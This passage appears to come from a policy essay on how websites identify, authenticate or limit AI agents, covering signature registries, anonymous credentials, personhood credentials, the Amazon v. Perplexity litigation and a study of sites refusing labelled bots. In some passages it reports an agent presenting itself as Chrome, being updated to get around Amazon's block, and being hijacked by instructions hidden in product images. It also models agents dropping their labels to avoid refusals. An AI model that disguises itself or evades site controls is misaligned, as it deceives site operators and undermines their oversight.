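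*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a way to share such lists. A provider would publish a "signature agent card" with its agent's name, contact details and the location of its keys. The card can also describe the agent's purpose, how many requests to expect from it, which robots.txt rules it follows, and whether it responds to a user's request or crawls by itself. A registry is a list of addresses where sites can find these cards, and its operator could keep it on GitHub or an ordinary file server.

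This registry is much simpler than the ones Hadfield and colleagues or the AI AGENT Act would create. Providers fill in the card themselves, nearly every field is optional, and the card doesn't give an agent's principal or spending limit. A listing would show only that the registry's operator chose to include the provider, so its value would depend on that operator's judgement. The proposal is also unfinished, and the format for request limits is still undecided.

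Cloudflare already runs its own directory, where operators submit their bots, follow the status of their submissions and declare how the bots use content (*BotBase for Operators*, 2026). It has given all its customers separate controls for search bots, agents and training crawlers, and in September it advertised tools for deciding who gets access and charging them for it (*Your site, your rules*, 2026). In November it added controls for personal agents (*See the agents, set the terms*, 2026).

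Critics object that this arrangement turns the large intermediaries into gatekeepers. Meunier and Major want each website to decide for itself, but a site owner who has never heard of travel-agent.example will probably accept whatever category and default setting the intermediary provides. One intermediary's decision could then affect a small provider's access to many websites. The intermediary also has a financial interest in that decision if it sells the tools for charging agents. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), a study of what websites serve to automated readers, also observes that agents' access depends on how intermediaries enforce rules. At the November 2025 meeting, Kevin O'Connor said he expected the overall effect on the ecosystem to be negative, though the minutes don't give his reasons.

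The group answers only briefly in its charter, recognising that new authentication methods can burden both bots and websites and committing to "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks". Its operational guidance is also supposed to address the effects on the openness of the web, but that is the document the group was due to finish in August 2026.

The protocol's design partly meets this commitment. A provider publishes its keys on its own domain without asking anyone's permission, any website can check them directly, and several registries can exist side by side. Meunier and Major also do not define a way for one site to share its assessment of an agent with another. An agent that Cloudflare rejects from its directory can therefore still prove its identity to a site that checks the keys itself.

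However, the design can't make websites do their own checking, and many pay an intermediary to avoid it. These intermediaries already block visitors by IP address and behaviour, so their power to do so doesn't come from signatures. Signatures could even weaken it a little, because a provider can take its domain and record of good conduct to a competing service, which it can't do with a rented IP address. How much this helps depends on whether competing services will recognise that record. The charter leaves reputation out of the group's work, so each intermediary can keep its own records and treat every newcomer as having no record.

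## The case for proving good standing without giving a name

Signatures are useful to websites because they make an agent recognisable from one visit to the next, and privacy advocates object to them for the same reason. They argue that a website seldom needs to know whose agent is visiting. An airline, for example, mainly needs some assurance that the agent will keep within its limits, which the agent could give without a name or a permanent number.

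### What an agent's requests reveal

Flanagan (2026) argues in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that agents may reveal more about people than browsing does. Their requests can show what a person wants, what constraints she has, and which decisions she is willing to hand over. Flanagan compares someone who visits a few airline websites with someone who tells an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount, and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out.

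Suppose Dana is going to Lisbon for a job interview. Her agent asks the airline about travelling with insulin, asks a hotel for a room near the firm's office, and looks up the firm's salaries on a job site. Each business learns something fairly harmless on its own. But if all three see the same identifier, anyone who obtains their records can work out that a customer with diabetes may be about to leave her job. They can also tell that the customer is Dana, even if the identifier doesn't contain her name, because the airline has her name from the ticket.

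Flanagan accepts some identification and thinks that settling liability is perhaps the most compelling reason for it. But a service can confirm that an agent is authorized to do something without learning who authorized it. Flanagan worries most about the details that agents and services exchange to establish trust, which could let services link a person's activities even if the agent's label never mentions the person.

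A government could do more with such records than a hotel could. If a registry had to certify that agents were safe, as well as record who is behind them, it might need access to their instructions and any information they hold about their users, including illnesses, travel plans and friends. Most people don't live in liberal democracies, and for many of them a promise to open the records only under due process offers little protection.

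One remedy would be to require IDs only for agents that belong to companies and governments, and to protect the anonymity of personal agents by law unless a court orders disclosure. This puts the burden on the more powerful parties, but a scammer can call an agent personal, and a website can't tell whether that is true.

### The civil-liberties objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, objected to Web Bot Auth in June 2026. It supports protecting websites from bots that overload them, but argues that cryptographic identification would also help sites block competitors, dissidents and anyone who hasn't paid for access.

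Some investigations depend on the website's owner not knowing who is looking. *“Stealth Crawlers” Are Not a Threat to the Open Web* (Noble, 2026) gives the example of The Markup, a non-profit news site that examined whether Amazon favours its own brands. The Markup made its crawlers look like ordinary Firefox browsers so that Amazon would show them what it shows shoppers. Noble also notes that Facebook shut down the accounts of researchers who had used automated tools to study misinformation there.

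New York's legislature passed a bill in 2026 that would make crawlers on news websites disclose who runs them and for what purpose. The bill, the New York State Senate's *New York stealth crawler prohibition act*, counts AI agents as crawlers. *EFF Joins 18 Civil Rights Organizations Calling on Governor Hochul* (Alajaji and Noble, 2026) reproduces part of a letter asking the governor to veto it. The signatories object especially that a publisher could get a subpoena to find out who runs a crawler without showing that the crawler had done anything wrong. Tim Kennedy, who runs a New York newspaper group, told GovTech that bots impose costs on publishers and that the bill requires only "a basic level of transparency".

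Bailey and Vartanian (2026), in *Breaking the Open Web Won’t Stop the Bad Bots*, reply that a publisher learns little about harm from knowing who sent a request. A company that gives its name and then sends 10,000 requests a minute would comply with the New York bill, while a journalist investigating anonymously would break it. They are right that a name doesn't reduce the load on a server, but a publisher can easily block a company that uses its own name and has much more trouble blocking one that keeps changing addresses.

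Bailey and Vartanian also cite *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, in which the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made people identify themselves before they could receive certain political publications. The comparison is strongest against a law that requires agents to identify themselves. It gives Dana no claim against an airline that chooses to turn away unidentified agents, because the First Amendment restricts only governments.

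### An anonymous fare search

Rescorla and Barnes accept that websites need to control automated traffic, but fear that a housing site might block a bot that checks for discrimination, or that a shop might block one that compares prices. In their system, Anonymous Bot Authentication, a bot proves to a website only that it belongs to an approved group.

Suppose Dana runs the travel agent on her own laptop and doesn't want to sign its requests with a key that leads to her. Under Anonymous Bot Authentication, the agent would do the following instead:

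1. It registers with an anchor, an organisation that vouches for bots. Each anchor sets its own policy, which might require a registered company, a domain name or a payment of $100.
2. The anchor gives the agent an endorsement, a signed file which certifies that the agent met the policy. The agent can use this file at any number of websites.
3. The agent visits the airline's website. The airline's moderator, which can be its own server or an outside service, asks for proof of an endorsement from an anchor that it trusts.
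4. The agent sends a zero-knowledge proof that it has such an endorsement, without sending the endorsement itself. It adds a nullifier, a code that reveals whether the agent has already used this endorsement here during the current period.
5. If the proof is valid and the nullifier is new, the moderator issues a credential with a usage limit, say 50 requests.
6. The agent presents the credential when it makes a request. The moderator checks it, subtracts one from the remaining count and returns a fresh credential.

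The airline now knows that a bot approved by this anchor is searching for fares. It can't tell from the credential whether the bot is Dana's, or whether it's the same bot that searched this morning.

The count in the last step has to stay hidden from the moderator. If the moderator could see that a visitor had 37 requests left, it could guess that this was the visitor who had 38 left a minute earlier. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) describes a type of credential that lets the moderator check whether the count is above a threshold, and raise or lower it, without seeing the count itself.

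### How to prove something without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A small example shows how this can work.

In this example, every result is a remainder after division by 23. The agent has a secret number, 7. It publishes 13, the remainder of 2⁷. With numbers this small, anyone could work back from 13 to 7, but nobody knows a practical way to do it on an ordinary computer when the numbers have hundreds of digits. The agent proves that it knows the secret like this:

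1. It picks a random number, 4, and sends the remainder of 2⁴, which is 16.
2. The airline replies with a random challenge, 3.
3. The agent calculates 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. The remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, so it can subtract 11 twice, and it sends 3.
4. The airline calculates 2³ = 8. It then calculates 16 × 13³ = 35,152, which also leaves a remainder of 8, and accepts the proof.

The two results match because 2 to the power of (4 + 3 × 7) equals 2⁴ × (2⁷)³. An impostor who didn't know the secret could prepare a good answer to one challenge, but would have to guess in advance which challenge the airline would send. The chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 11 here and negligible with large numbers. The airline can't work out the secret from the answer because the agent added a random number when calculating it, which made every answer from 0 to 10 equally likely whatever the secret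 was.

In this example, the airline still sees the public number 13, which would work as an identifier, so Anonymous Bot Authentication has to hide more. The agent proves, without showing its file, that the file has a valid signature from the anchor and that it computed the nullifier correctly. Rescorla and Barnes would use Longfellow, a general-purpose proof system that can handle such complicated statements. These proofs take far more computation than presenting a credential, so the agent makes one when it first arrives and presents a credential afterwards.

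The nullifier depends on the endorsement, the moderator's domain name and the current time window. If the agent asks the airline for another credential in the same window, it has to send the same nullifier, and the moderator can refuse. At the hotel it sends a different one, so the two businesses can't use nullifiers to match their records. The nullifier works much like a pairwise pseudonym that expires, except that no registry keeps the name behind it.

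The design is at an early stage. Rescorla and Barnes warn that their draft has not had significant security analysis. It builds on *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026). They point out that MoLE's nullifier seems to leave out the moderator's name, which might stop an agent from using one endorsement at several sites. MoLE's IETF mailing list does not belong to a working group. Meunier also co-wrote the signature draft at the centre of Web Bot Auth, so the two approaches are not entirely the work of separate groups.

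### What a website gives up

Rescorla and Barnes are frank that anonymity rules out some of the things that websites want from authentication:

| What a website might want | Under Anonymous Bot Authentication |
|---|---|
| Limit each bot's requests | Possible |
| Admit only bots that meet a condition, such as paying or belonging to a non-profit | Possible, if an anchor checks the condition |
| Tell approved bots from strangers on a shared IP address | Possible |
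| Show bots different pages from those people see | Possible, if bots and people use different anchors |
| Admit or block a particular bot by name | Mostly impossible |
| Audit what a particular bot did | Impossible |
| Build up a reputation for each bot | Impossible; the anchor has to judge its bots |

"Mostly" is needed because a website can get close to a list of named bots by using many anchors with narrow policies. Narrower policies give websites more control but make individual bots easier to identify. For example, if an anchor vouches only for non-profit archives in Portugal and has three members, the website can nearly guess which one is visiting.

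People can also evade the limits on requests by collecting more endorsements. Schlesinger and colleagues show that if each endorsement allows X requests before the moderator cuts off access, someone with E endorsements can make X × E requests. Reserving 300 seats, one per request, would take six endorsements at 50 requests each. Those would cost $600 at $100 per endorsement, but almost nothing if the anchor accepted any free email address. Mozilla therefore wants anchors to rely on something scarce, such as a paid subscription or a phone number. Apple's Private Access Tokens use the device itself.

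Anonymous Bot Authentication wouldn't have helped The Markup much. Its crawlers needed to pass for shoppers, and a credential from an anchor for bots would have shown Amazon they were bots. Under Mozilla's design, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), an agent can carry the credential that its user's browser already holds. Schlesinger and colleagues say the website then can't tell from the credential whether the agent or the user is making the request. If the agent misbehaves, the user loses access too, which gives the user a reason to supervise it. However, the agent no longer identifies itself as an agent.

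### Why nobody can trace a fully anonymous agent

A system can't both let investigators name wrongdoers and guarantee anonymity to everyone else, because nobody can tell in advance who the wrongdoers will be. If the anchor, the moderator and a court could together work out who sent one request, they could do the same for any request, including a journalist's, and every user's anonymity would last only as long as they chose to respect it. If no combination of parties can do this, even a court order can't reveal who sent a request.

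Schlesinger and colleagues choose anonymity, and want it to hold even if anchors and moderators pool their records, or if someone who stores today's messages later gets a powerful quantum computer. Hadfield and colleagues take a middle position with escrowed pseudonyms, which hide a name from websites but let a custodian reveal it. Splitting the record between two custodians, so that neither could open it alone, would make abuse harder, but the two could still choose or be forced to open it together.

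Anonymity still allows some punishment. If Dana's agent starts reserving seats that it doesn't pay for, the moderator can refuse to return a fresh credential. The nullifier then prevents the agent from using the same endorsement to get another credential until the time window ends. The airline has stopped the agent without learning whose it is, but the airline can't bill Dana for the lost sales.

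If an agent floods a site with fare searches, stopping it is enough, but a scam victim needs someone to sue. This suggests using anonymous credentials for reading and searching, and a traceable pseudonym for payments and other acts that can cause lasting harm. Dana would lose little privacy by buying her ticket under a traceable pseudonym, since the ticket carries her name anyway. Her searches reveal more about her plans, and they would stay anonymous.

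In practice they would be less anonymous than in theory. The airline and the hotel could still match Dana's visits by her home IP address. Schlesinger and colleagues list other leaks, such as the timing of requests and the quirks of a particular browser. A dishonest anchor could also identify customers by using a different key for each one. Rescorla and Barnes suggest that public checks on whether everyone sees the same keys may expose this.

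### Proving that the human is human

Another way to separate people from software is to give people a credential instead of labelling agents. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that lets someone prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing which person. The website would know less about a visitor who showed no credential.

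The scheme relies on AI systems being unable to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. An issuer, such as a government office, might check a passport or tax number and give each person at most one credential. The holder appears under a different pseudonym at each website, and the issuer can't trace where the holder uses the credential. Estonia's ID card also uses cryptography, but it isn't meant to hide who is using it.

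Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers, so that no single one can shut a person out. A person could then get one credential from each issuer, which weakens the limit on fake accounts but doesn't remove it. If there were five issuers and a website accepted one account per credential, a spammer who wanted 10,000 accounts would need the credentials of at least 2,000 people. Today, the spammer may need only 10,000 email addresses.

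A personhood credential proves that a person enrolled, but not that a person is using the account. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone could open an account with a credential and hand the account to an AI agent, and that the website would have to look for signs of this, such as activity at all hours. They also expect that, without limits on use, people would verify accounts for money and pass them to bots. The credential is therefore better at limiting how many accounts one person controls than at telling people from agents.

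Dana could also use her credential to show that a real person stands behind her AI travel agent. A website that caught the agent breaking its rules could then suspend her credential on that site. Websites could also recognise when several agents have the same principal, which would make it harder for one seller to pose as five bidders in an auction. But as Adler and colleagues point out, a victim still couldn't sue, because the credential doesn't identify the principal.

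### Who bears the burden

Personhood credentials require some work from everyone, including people who have never used an agent, whereas registers and signatures leave most of the work to the people who build and run agents. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential, and a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. They recommend that websites require credentials only for extra features and keep the basic service open to all.

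That may be hard to sustain. Adler and colleagues expect trustworthy principals to verify their agents voluntarily, which would make the remaining agents look suspicious. *PACT the open web doesn’t need another trust oligopoly* (2026) describes nearly the same process as a danger. Websites first offer a token as a way to skip a puzzle. As more visitors carry one, each site becomes a little more suspicious of those who don't, until a visitor without a token can hardly get in, although nobody decided to require it. Both accounts are plausible. The main difference is that Adler and colleagues are thinking of fraudsters without tokens, while the critique focuses on archivists, security researchers, users of the anonymity network Tor and people with old computers.

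In June 2026, Cloudflare, Shopify and the makers of Firefox, Chrome and Edge announced PACT, as Techzine's *Cloudflare and browsers launch PACT to against bot abuse* reported. The critique responded to that announcement, objecting that the companies hadn't settled who may issue tokens. A program that scans the internet for security flaws has no person behind each visit and no account anywhere, so an issuer that vouches only for people can't help it. Rescorla and Barnes's anchors could help it, because an anchor may vouch for a company or a non-profit. An archive could then prove its status without telling each website which archive it is.

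Proving good standing without giving a name would still require an anchor that websites accept. Having few anchors would spare bots from registering repeatedly, but it would give those anchors a lot of power over who gets in. Mozilla's answer is to allow many anchors and hide which one a visitor used. The moderator then has to give every newcomer the same starting limit, in practice the one it would give customers of the weakest anchor it accepts. This gives websites a reason to drop weak anchors. An anchor that accepts free email accounts would probably be among the first dropped, and people who can't afford a subscription are the most likely to depend on it.

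## The case against a duty to announce, and what announcing costs an agent

Every scheme so far requires an agent to present something of its own, if only an anonymous token. Perplexity, an AI company that makes a browser called Comet, argues that an agent working for a user has no duty to do this for websites. On this view the agent takes the place of the user's browser, which nobody expects to identify itself as a separate party. Amazon sued to keep Perplexity's agent out of its store. Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reports that Perplexity told a US appeals court in April that its agent acts no differently from a person using a web browser.

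### The agent as browser

Suppose Dana needs a suitcase for Lisbon and asks Comet to buy one on Amazon, where she is already logged in. The law firm note Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains how Comet works, and the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. Dana's browser loads a page from Amazon, sending the cookie that marks her as logged in.
2. Comet's assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
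3. A model there chooses the next action, such as clicking "Add to basket", and returns it to the browser.
4. The browser clicks, and Amazon receives a request from Dana's computer with Dana's cookie.

In this account, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), in a court brief that Mozilla joined, adds that Dana's password stays on her own device. It warns that if websites could forbid tools like this one, they could also forbid password managers and screen readers.

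Rescorla, who co-wrote Anonymous Bot Authentication, makes the technical case in Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*. Browsers have long worked for the user, even against a site's wishes. People block ads, translate pages and change fonts without asking permission. Amazon's search results include products that sellers paid to place near the top, and an agent can skip them and rank suitcases by what Dana asked for. Rescorla sees this as one more browser feature. If Amazon can use its terms of service to make agents identify themselves, and hold the browser's maker responsible when they don't, another site could do the same to browsers that block ads.

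Rescorla also defends Comet's use of Chrome's User-Agent string. Chrome's own string contains the names of Mozilla and Safari, because websites used to withhold features from browsers they didn't recognise. Vivaldi and Brave, two other browsers built on Chromium, mostly send Chrome's string for similar reasons. These precedents are a good answer to the charge that Comet forged an identity, but they don't explain why Perplexity refused to mark the agent's requests after Amazon asked it to. Perplexity probably refused because Amazon would have used the mark to block those requests.

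The comparison with a browser is weakest where the agent makes decisions. Dana still picks the suitcase when she uses an ad blocker, but with Comet a model picks it, and a seller could hide an instruction to the model in a product photo. Rescorla accepts that this is a new kind of threat but considers it no worse than an ordinary security flaw that lets an attacker take over a browser. Rescorla also points out that a vendor could send the browser commands the user never asked for, which it would carry out under the user's login. A request from Dana's computer is therefore weak evidence that Dana directed it, and Amazon has no good way to check.

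### Amazon's case for identification

Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba set out the opposing case in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter to Perplexity dated October 31, 2025 (Kaba, 2025). He argued that a store can only monitor agents, and restrict those that put customers' data at risk, if it knows which visitors are agents. He cited security researchers who had tricked Comet into handing over private data. He also complained that Comet might miss the best price or delivery option and didn't offer to add a purchase to a delivery already on its way.

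The letter also gives Amazon's version of how the dispute began. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself, and it agreed to stop. The browser argument doesn't apply to those orders, because Perplexity was the account holder. In August 2025, Amazon found Comet's agent operating in customers' own accounts while identifying itself as Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked it. Within 24 hours, Kaba wrote, Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around the block.

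Amazon publicly compared Comet to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which deal openly with restaurants and airlines and respect a business's decision not to take part. Perplexity would presumably prefer a comparison with a personal assistant. If Dana sent a human assistant to buy the suitcase, the shop wouldn't expect him to say who he worked for. But a provider looks more like the travel agency, because it can change how millions of purchases happen with one software update, while an assistant serves one employer.

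Amazon asks agents to do two separate things, identify themselves and accept its decision about what they may do. Its terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and then limit them to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent that obeyed could read about suitcases but couldn't log in to Dana's account and buy one. Perplexity's objection to identification is therefore largely an objection to Amazon's veto. Security is a decent reason to want to know which visitors are agents, but a less convincing reason to exclude every agent that identifies itself.

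### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California in November 2025, accusing it of trespass with "code rather than a lockpick", as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Perplexity called Amazon's threats bullying. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so the courts had to ask who was accessing Amazon's computers and whose permission that required.

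On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that would have kept Comet's agent out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. She found that a user's permission isn't necessarily Amazon's permission, according to The Fashion Law's *Court Blocks Perplexity from Accessing Amazon in Agentic AI Lawsuit*. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company kept using Facebook with its users' consent after Facebook had told it to stop. The courts put the order on hold during Perplexity's appeal, so it didn't take effect.

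At the appeal hearing, Amazon's lawyer argued that if someone cut the connection between Comet and Perplexity's servers, the shopping would stop, so the user couldn't be the only one accessing the store. Rescorla answers that Perplexity could have put a smaller model on the user's computer, and Amazon would have been just as unhappy.

The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the injunction on August 4. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the main passages. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the judges called Comet's assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Because the user's browser communicated with Amazon, they reasoned that the user had accessed the store and Perplexity had not. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for shopping with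 an agent. They rejected the claim under California law for the same reasons.

Neither court ruled on whether agents must identify themselves. Chesney decided whose authorisation counts, and the appeals judges decided who does the accessing. The appeals judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its agent's actions under other laws. They also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The customers are the ones who agreed to those terms, so Amazon might close Dana's account or even sue her. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, asks what the ruling means for users like her.

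Contract claims can also succeed against a company that has won under the CFAA. According to Ropes & Gray, the data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit in 2022 that collecting public LinkedIn profiles wasn't hacking. A lower court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

The ruling depends on which computer contacts Amazon. An agent that runs on its provider's own servers contacts websites directly, so a court might well decide that the provider is accessing them. A provider that wants to avoid being sued under the CFAA therefore has a reason to run its agent in the user's browser, where the agent is hardest to tell from its user. The provider would then give up signing every request on its own servers, which are the most dependable place to do it.

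On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reported on September 21 that Amazon had then amended its complaint, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Amazon also blocked Meta's Muse from its store. The accusation against Perplexity could matter a lot if it concerns what Perplexity's servers do, because the August ruling accepted that they never contacted Amazon directly. Perplexity has so far defeated only the injunction, and the lawsuit continues.

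### Do agents that identify themselves get worse treatment?

Cloudflare had already made a similar accusation in August 2025, when it wrote that Perplexity was using undeclared crawlers, under a generic browser string, to reach sites that had barred its crawlers. Perplexity replied that fetching a page because a user has just asked about it isn't crawling, and that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. The first point repeats the browser argument, and it wouldn't excuse collecting pages that no user had asked for.

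*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* treats the switch to a browser string as a response to an incentive and measures its size. The researchers started with the 10,000 most popular sites on a list from October 18, 2026. Removing duplicates and sites that didn't serve pages reliably to Chrome left 4,705. They requested each site's home page and up to two other pages under 16 identities, including Chrome, several AI companies' bots and a made-up research bot. They sent the requests in random order from the same university network, through software that imitated Chrome, so almost nothing varied except the name in the User-Agent string.

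Pages also change on their own, for example when an advertisement rotates, so the researchers fetched every page as Chrome three times, at the start, at the end and at a random point in between. They counted a refusal only if all three Chrome visits succeeded, and a change only if the differences between those visits could not explain its size.

| Name sent with the request | Sites that refused it | Sites that changed the page |
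|---|---|---|
| Chrome (the extra visit, as a check) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Made-up research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Perplexity-User | 20.3% | 3.4% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| python-requests, a common programming tool | 23.1% | 2.6% |
| ClaudeBot, which collects training data | 27.8% | 4.1% |

The names ending in "User" belong to programs that fetch a page when somebody asks a chatbot about it. About a fifth of the sites refused these names, and 88% of the refusals came without warning, from sites whose robots.txt file didn't exclude the program. Shops refused them more often than most sites, at 29%. When the same software called itself Chrome instead of an AI bot, 61% of the refusals disappeared. The rest presumably came from sites that detected that the software wasn't a full browser.

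The researchers sent ChatGPT's name from addresses that OpenAI doesn't own, as an impostor would, so their results don't show that an honest agent would lose access to a fifth of the web. They also had Anthropic's own fetching program request 180 of the pages that had refused their copy of Claude-User. It received 77% of them. It didn't fetch another 14% because of its own rules, and the websites blocked only 2%. Most of the original refusals therefore happened because the visitor couldn't prove the name it gave.

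A small provider wouldn't normally call its agent ChatGPT-User either. If the three-person company behind travel-agent.example sent its own unfamiliar name, its closest match in the table would be the research bot, which 5.7% of sites refused. That is still about eleven times the rate for Firefox. The refusal rate also depends heavily on which company protects the site. Among sites behind Akamai, a large competitor of Cloudflare, 32% refused the research bot, compared with 0.9% of those behind Cloudflare. More sites may refuse the agent as the company succeeds, since sites refuse names they recognise as automated far more often than a name they have never seen.

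People who build their own agents probably fare worst. If Dana wrote a small agent and left the default settings alone, it might well identify itself as python-requests, which is accurate, and 23% of sites would block it. She has no published block of addresses that sites could use to verify whose agent it is. The researchers recommend signed requests as the remedy, and their results make that plausible. But Anthropic's program came from a published address and also used different software from their copy, so they haven't shown that a signature alone would have gained the same access.

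The refusals affect users as well as providers. When the researchers had AI models answer questions from the refusal page instead of the real one, the answers were almost always materially different. Sites changed pages much less often than they refused access, and they made many of those changes for any unfamiliar bot. In the clearest case of special treatment, a major news publisher added a bank's sponsored text to the pages it sent to AI bots, but not to those it sent to people and Googlebot. A user whose agent read that page would have no reason to suspect an advertisement.

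Because the study covers only reading, with no logins or shopping baskets, its figures don't show how often a site would stop an identified agent from making a purchase. Under its terms, Amazon would stop every such purchase.

### How a penalty for honesty unravels a voluntary default

A voluntary default can last despite a small penalty for identifying agents if providers benefit from being recognisable in other ways, such as protection from impostors. It becomes unstable when the most valuable agents have the most to gain from hiding their identity.

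Suppose 1,000 visits a day to the airline's website carry an agent label. Shopping agents make 300 of them and buy a ticket on one visit in ten. Crawlers make the other 700 and buy nothing. The airline gets 30 sales from this traffic, or 3 per 100 visits, and considers traffic worth the cost of serving if it brings more than 2 per 100. Even so, its security software blocks a fifth of labelled visits.

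The shopping agents' users notice, and some move to a competitor whose agent calls itself Chrome and always gets through. In response, the providers that send half of the shopping visits drop their labels. The airline now sees 850 labelled visits that would bring 15 sales, fewer than 2 per 100, and it reasonably decides to block them all. The providers that kept their labels lose every sale. The airline's records also show more purchases by visitors using Chrome, so it looks as if only people buy tickets.

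In this example, only the providers that dropped their labels could be said to act in bad faith. The airline could prevent the collapse if it could tell shopping agents from crawlers, which the more detailed signature agent cards are meant to allow. It could also get better at catching unlabelled agents, so that they gain less by hiding. If it does neither, providers have more reason to drop their labels as others do.

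A legal guarantee of access, like the one S. 5051 would give registered agents on large platforms, would prohibit platforms from refusing agents that identify themselves. Amazon, for example, couldn't confine such an agent to public pages. But a platform could still penalize Dana's agent in subtler ways, by showing it higher prices or pages full of sponsored text. The guarantee would therefore also have to cover what the agent receives. A regulator could check compliance by fetching the same page as an agent and as a browser, much as the cloaking researchers did.

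Platforms would also need exceptions for floods of requests and hijacked agents. A company that wanted to keep out a rival's agent would surely read those exceptions broadly, and Amazon already gives security as a reason for excluding Comet. A guarantee would also take away some of website owners' freedom to decide how to sell.

### Limiting the action instead of naming the actor

In *Know Your Agent*, Tom Loosemore (2026), a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, advises public services and established businesses to prepare for some agents that sign their requests and others that they can't distinguish from customers. If an agent offers evidence of who runs it and what its user allowed, they should check the evidence and keep a record. But they should limit any action that matters, with or without such evidence. Loosemore's examples are capping spending, asking the person again to confirm,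 sending a receipt and providing a way to undo the action.

Loosemore recommends that businesses treat a valid login session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human clicked the button. After Amazon v. Perplexity, that seems like the only safe assumption for an American shop.

Suppose Dana's agent works in her browser and the airline mistakes it for her. The airline lets each account hold at most nine unpaid seats, so the agent can't reserve 300. When the agent tries to buy a $940 ticket, the airline sends the price to Dana's phone and waits for her approval. She sees that it exceeds her $900 limit and declines. The airline has prevented the overspending without knowing that an agent was involved or that Dana had a limit. A signature or registry entry alone would not have prevented it. If she approves a purchase by mistake, she gets a receipt and perhaps a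 day to cancel.

The confirmation has to reach Dana by a route the agent doesn't control. If the airline emailed her a link and the agent could read her email, the agent could approve its own purchase. She may also stop reading the messages if she gets twenty a day. Since the airline can't tell agents from people, every customer has to put up with the same checks. These are good reasons to save confirmation for large or unusual actions, as Loosemore suggests.

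Loosemore's flow chart includes a stricter rule for agents that arrive openly: "No signature, no entry." The rule makes sense for a separate entrance built for agents, but it would penalize honesty again if the ordinary website stayed open. An unsigned agent that admitted to being software would be turned away, while the same agent could log in as Dana and be treated as a customer. A business could avoid this by letting unsigned agents do whatever an ordinary login can do, under the same caps.

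Controls on what an agent does work best when the harm happens through an account and the business can reverse it. They can limit what a hijacked agent spends, catch honest mistakes and leave a record for settling disputes. Loosemore thinks early payment schemes show how a signed instruction, a restricted means of payment and a proper record might fit together, but doesn't yet know whether the approach will work for benefits, health or housing. A family that loses a flat because an agent withdrew their application can't always get it back by reversing the withdrawal.

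Sheer volume is harder to control this way. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. Each objection came from someone entitled to object, so a cap per person would not have reduced the number. An airline also has trouble limiting a flood of fare searches from visitors without accounts, because it has to set limits by IP address instead.

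The airline's caps also don't help people who never deal with the airline, such as victims of a phone scam, who still need someone to trace the agent that called them. Each website's limits protect only that website, whereas a provider whose faulty agent is active on 5,000 websites can stop it on all of them with one shutdown, if someone knows which provider to contact. And the clerk at the Lisbon hotel doesn't learn from a receipt sent to Dana that software wrote the email he is answering. Bot disclosure laws try to remedy that kind of ignorance.

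## What laws requiring bots to disclose themselves have achieved

The clerk in Lisbon assumes that Dana wrote the email asking for a quiet room. California passed the first US law on bot disclosure in 2018, long enough ago to see what such laws achieve.

### California's intent test

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot online to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity. But the ban applies only if the bot's user intends to deceive that person about the message's content in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote.

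Suppose Dana's agent emails a hotel in San Diego to ask for a quiet room and signs the email "Dana". The clerk wrongly believes Dana wrote it, but everything in the email is true, so nobody has broken the law. The agent may not even count as a bot, which the law defines as an online account whose activity is wholly or almost wholly automated. If the agent uses Dana's own mailbox and she still answers half her mail herself, the account isn't a bot. This definition fits a fake account that praises a candidate all day much better than an agent that uses its user's account.

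Anyone who discloses that a bot is a bot is not liable. The disclosure must be clear and conspicuous, but it doesn't have to include an identifier or name the person responsible, and there is no register of bots.

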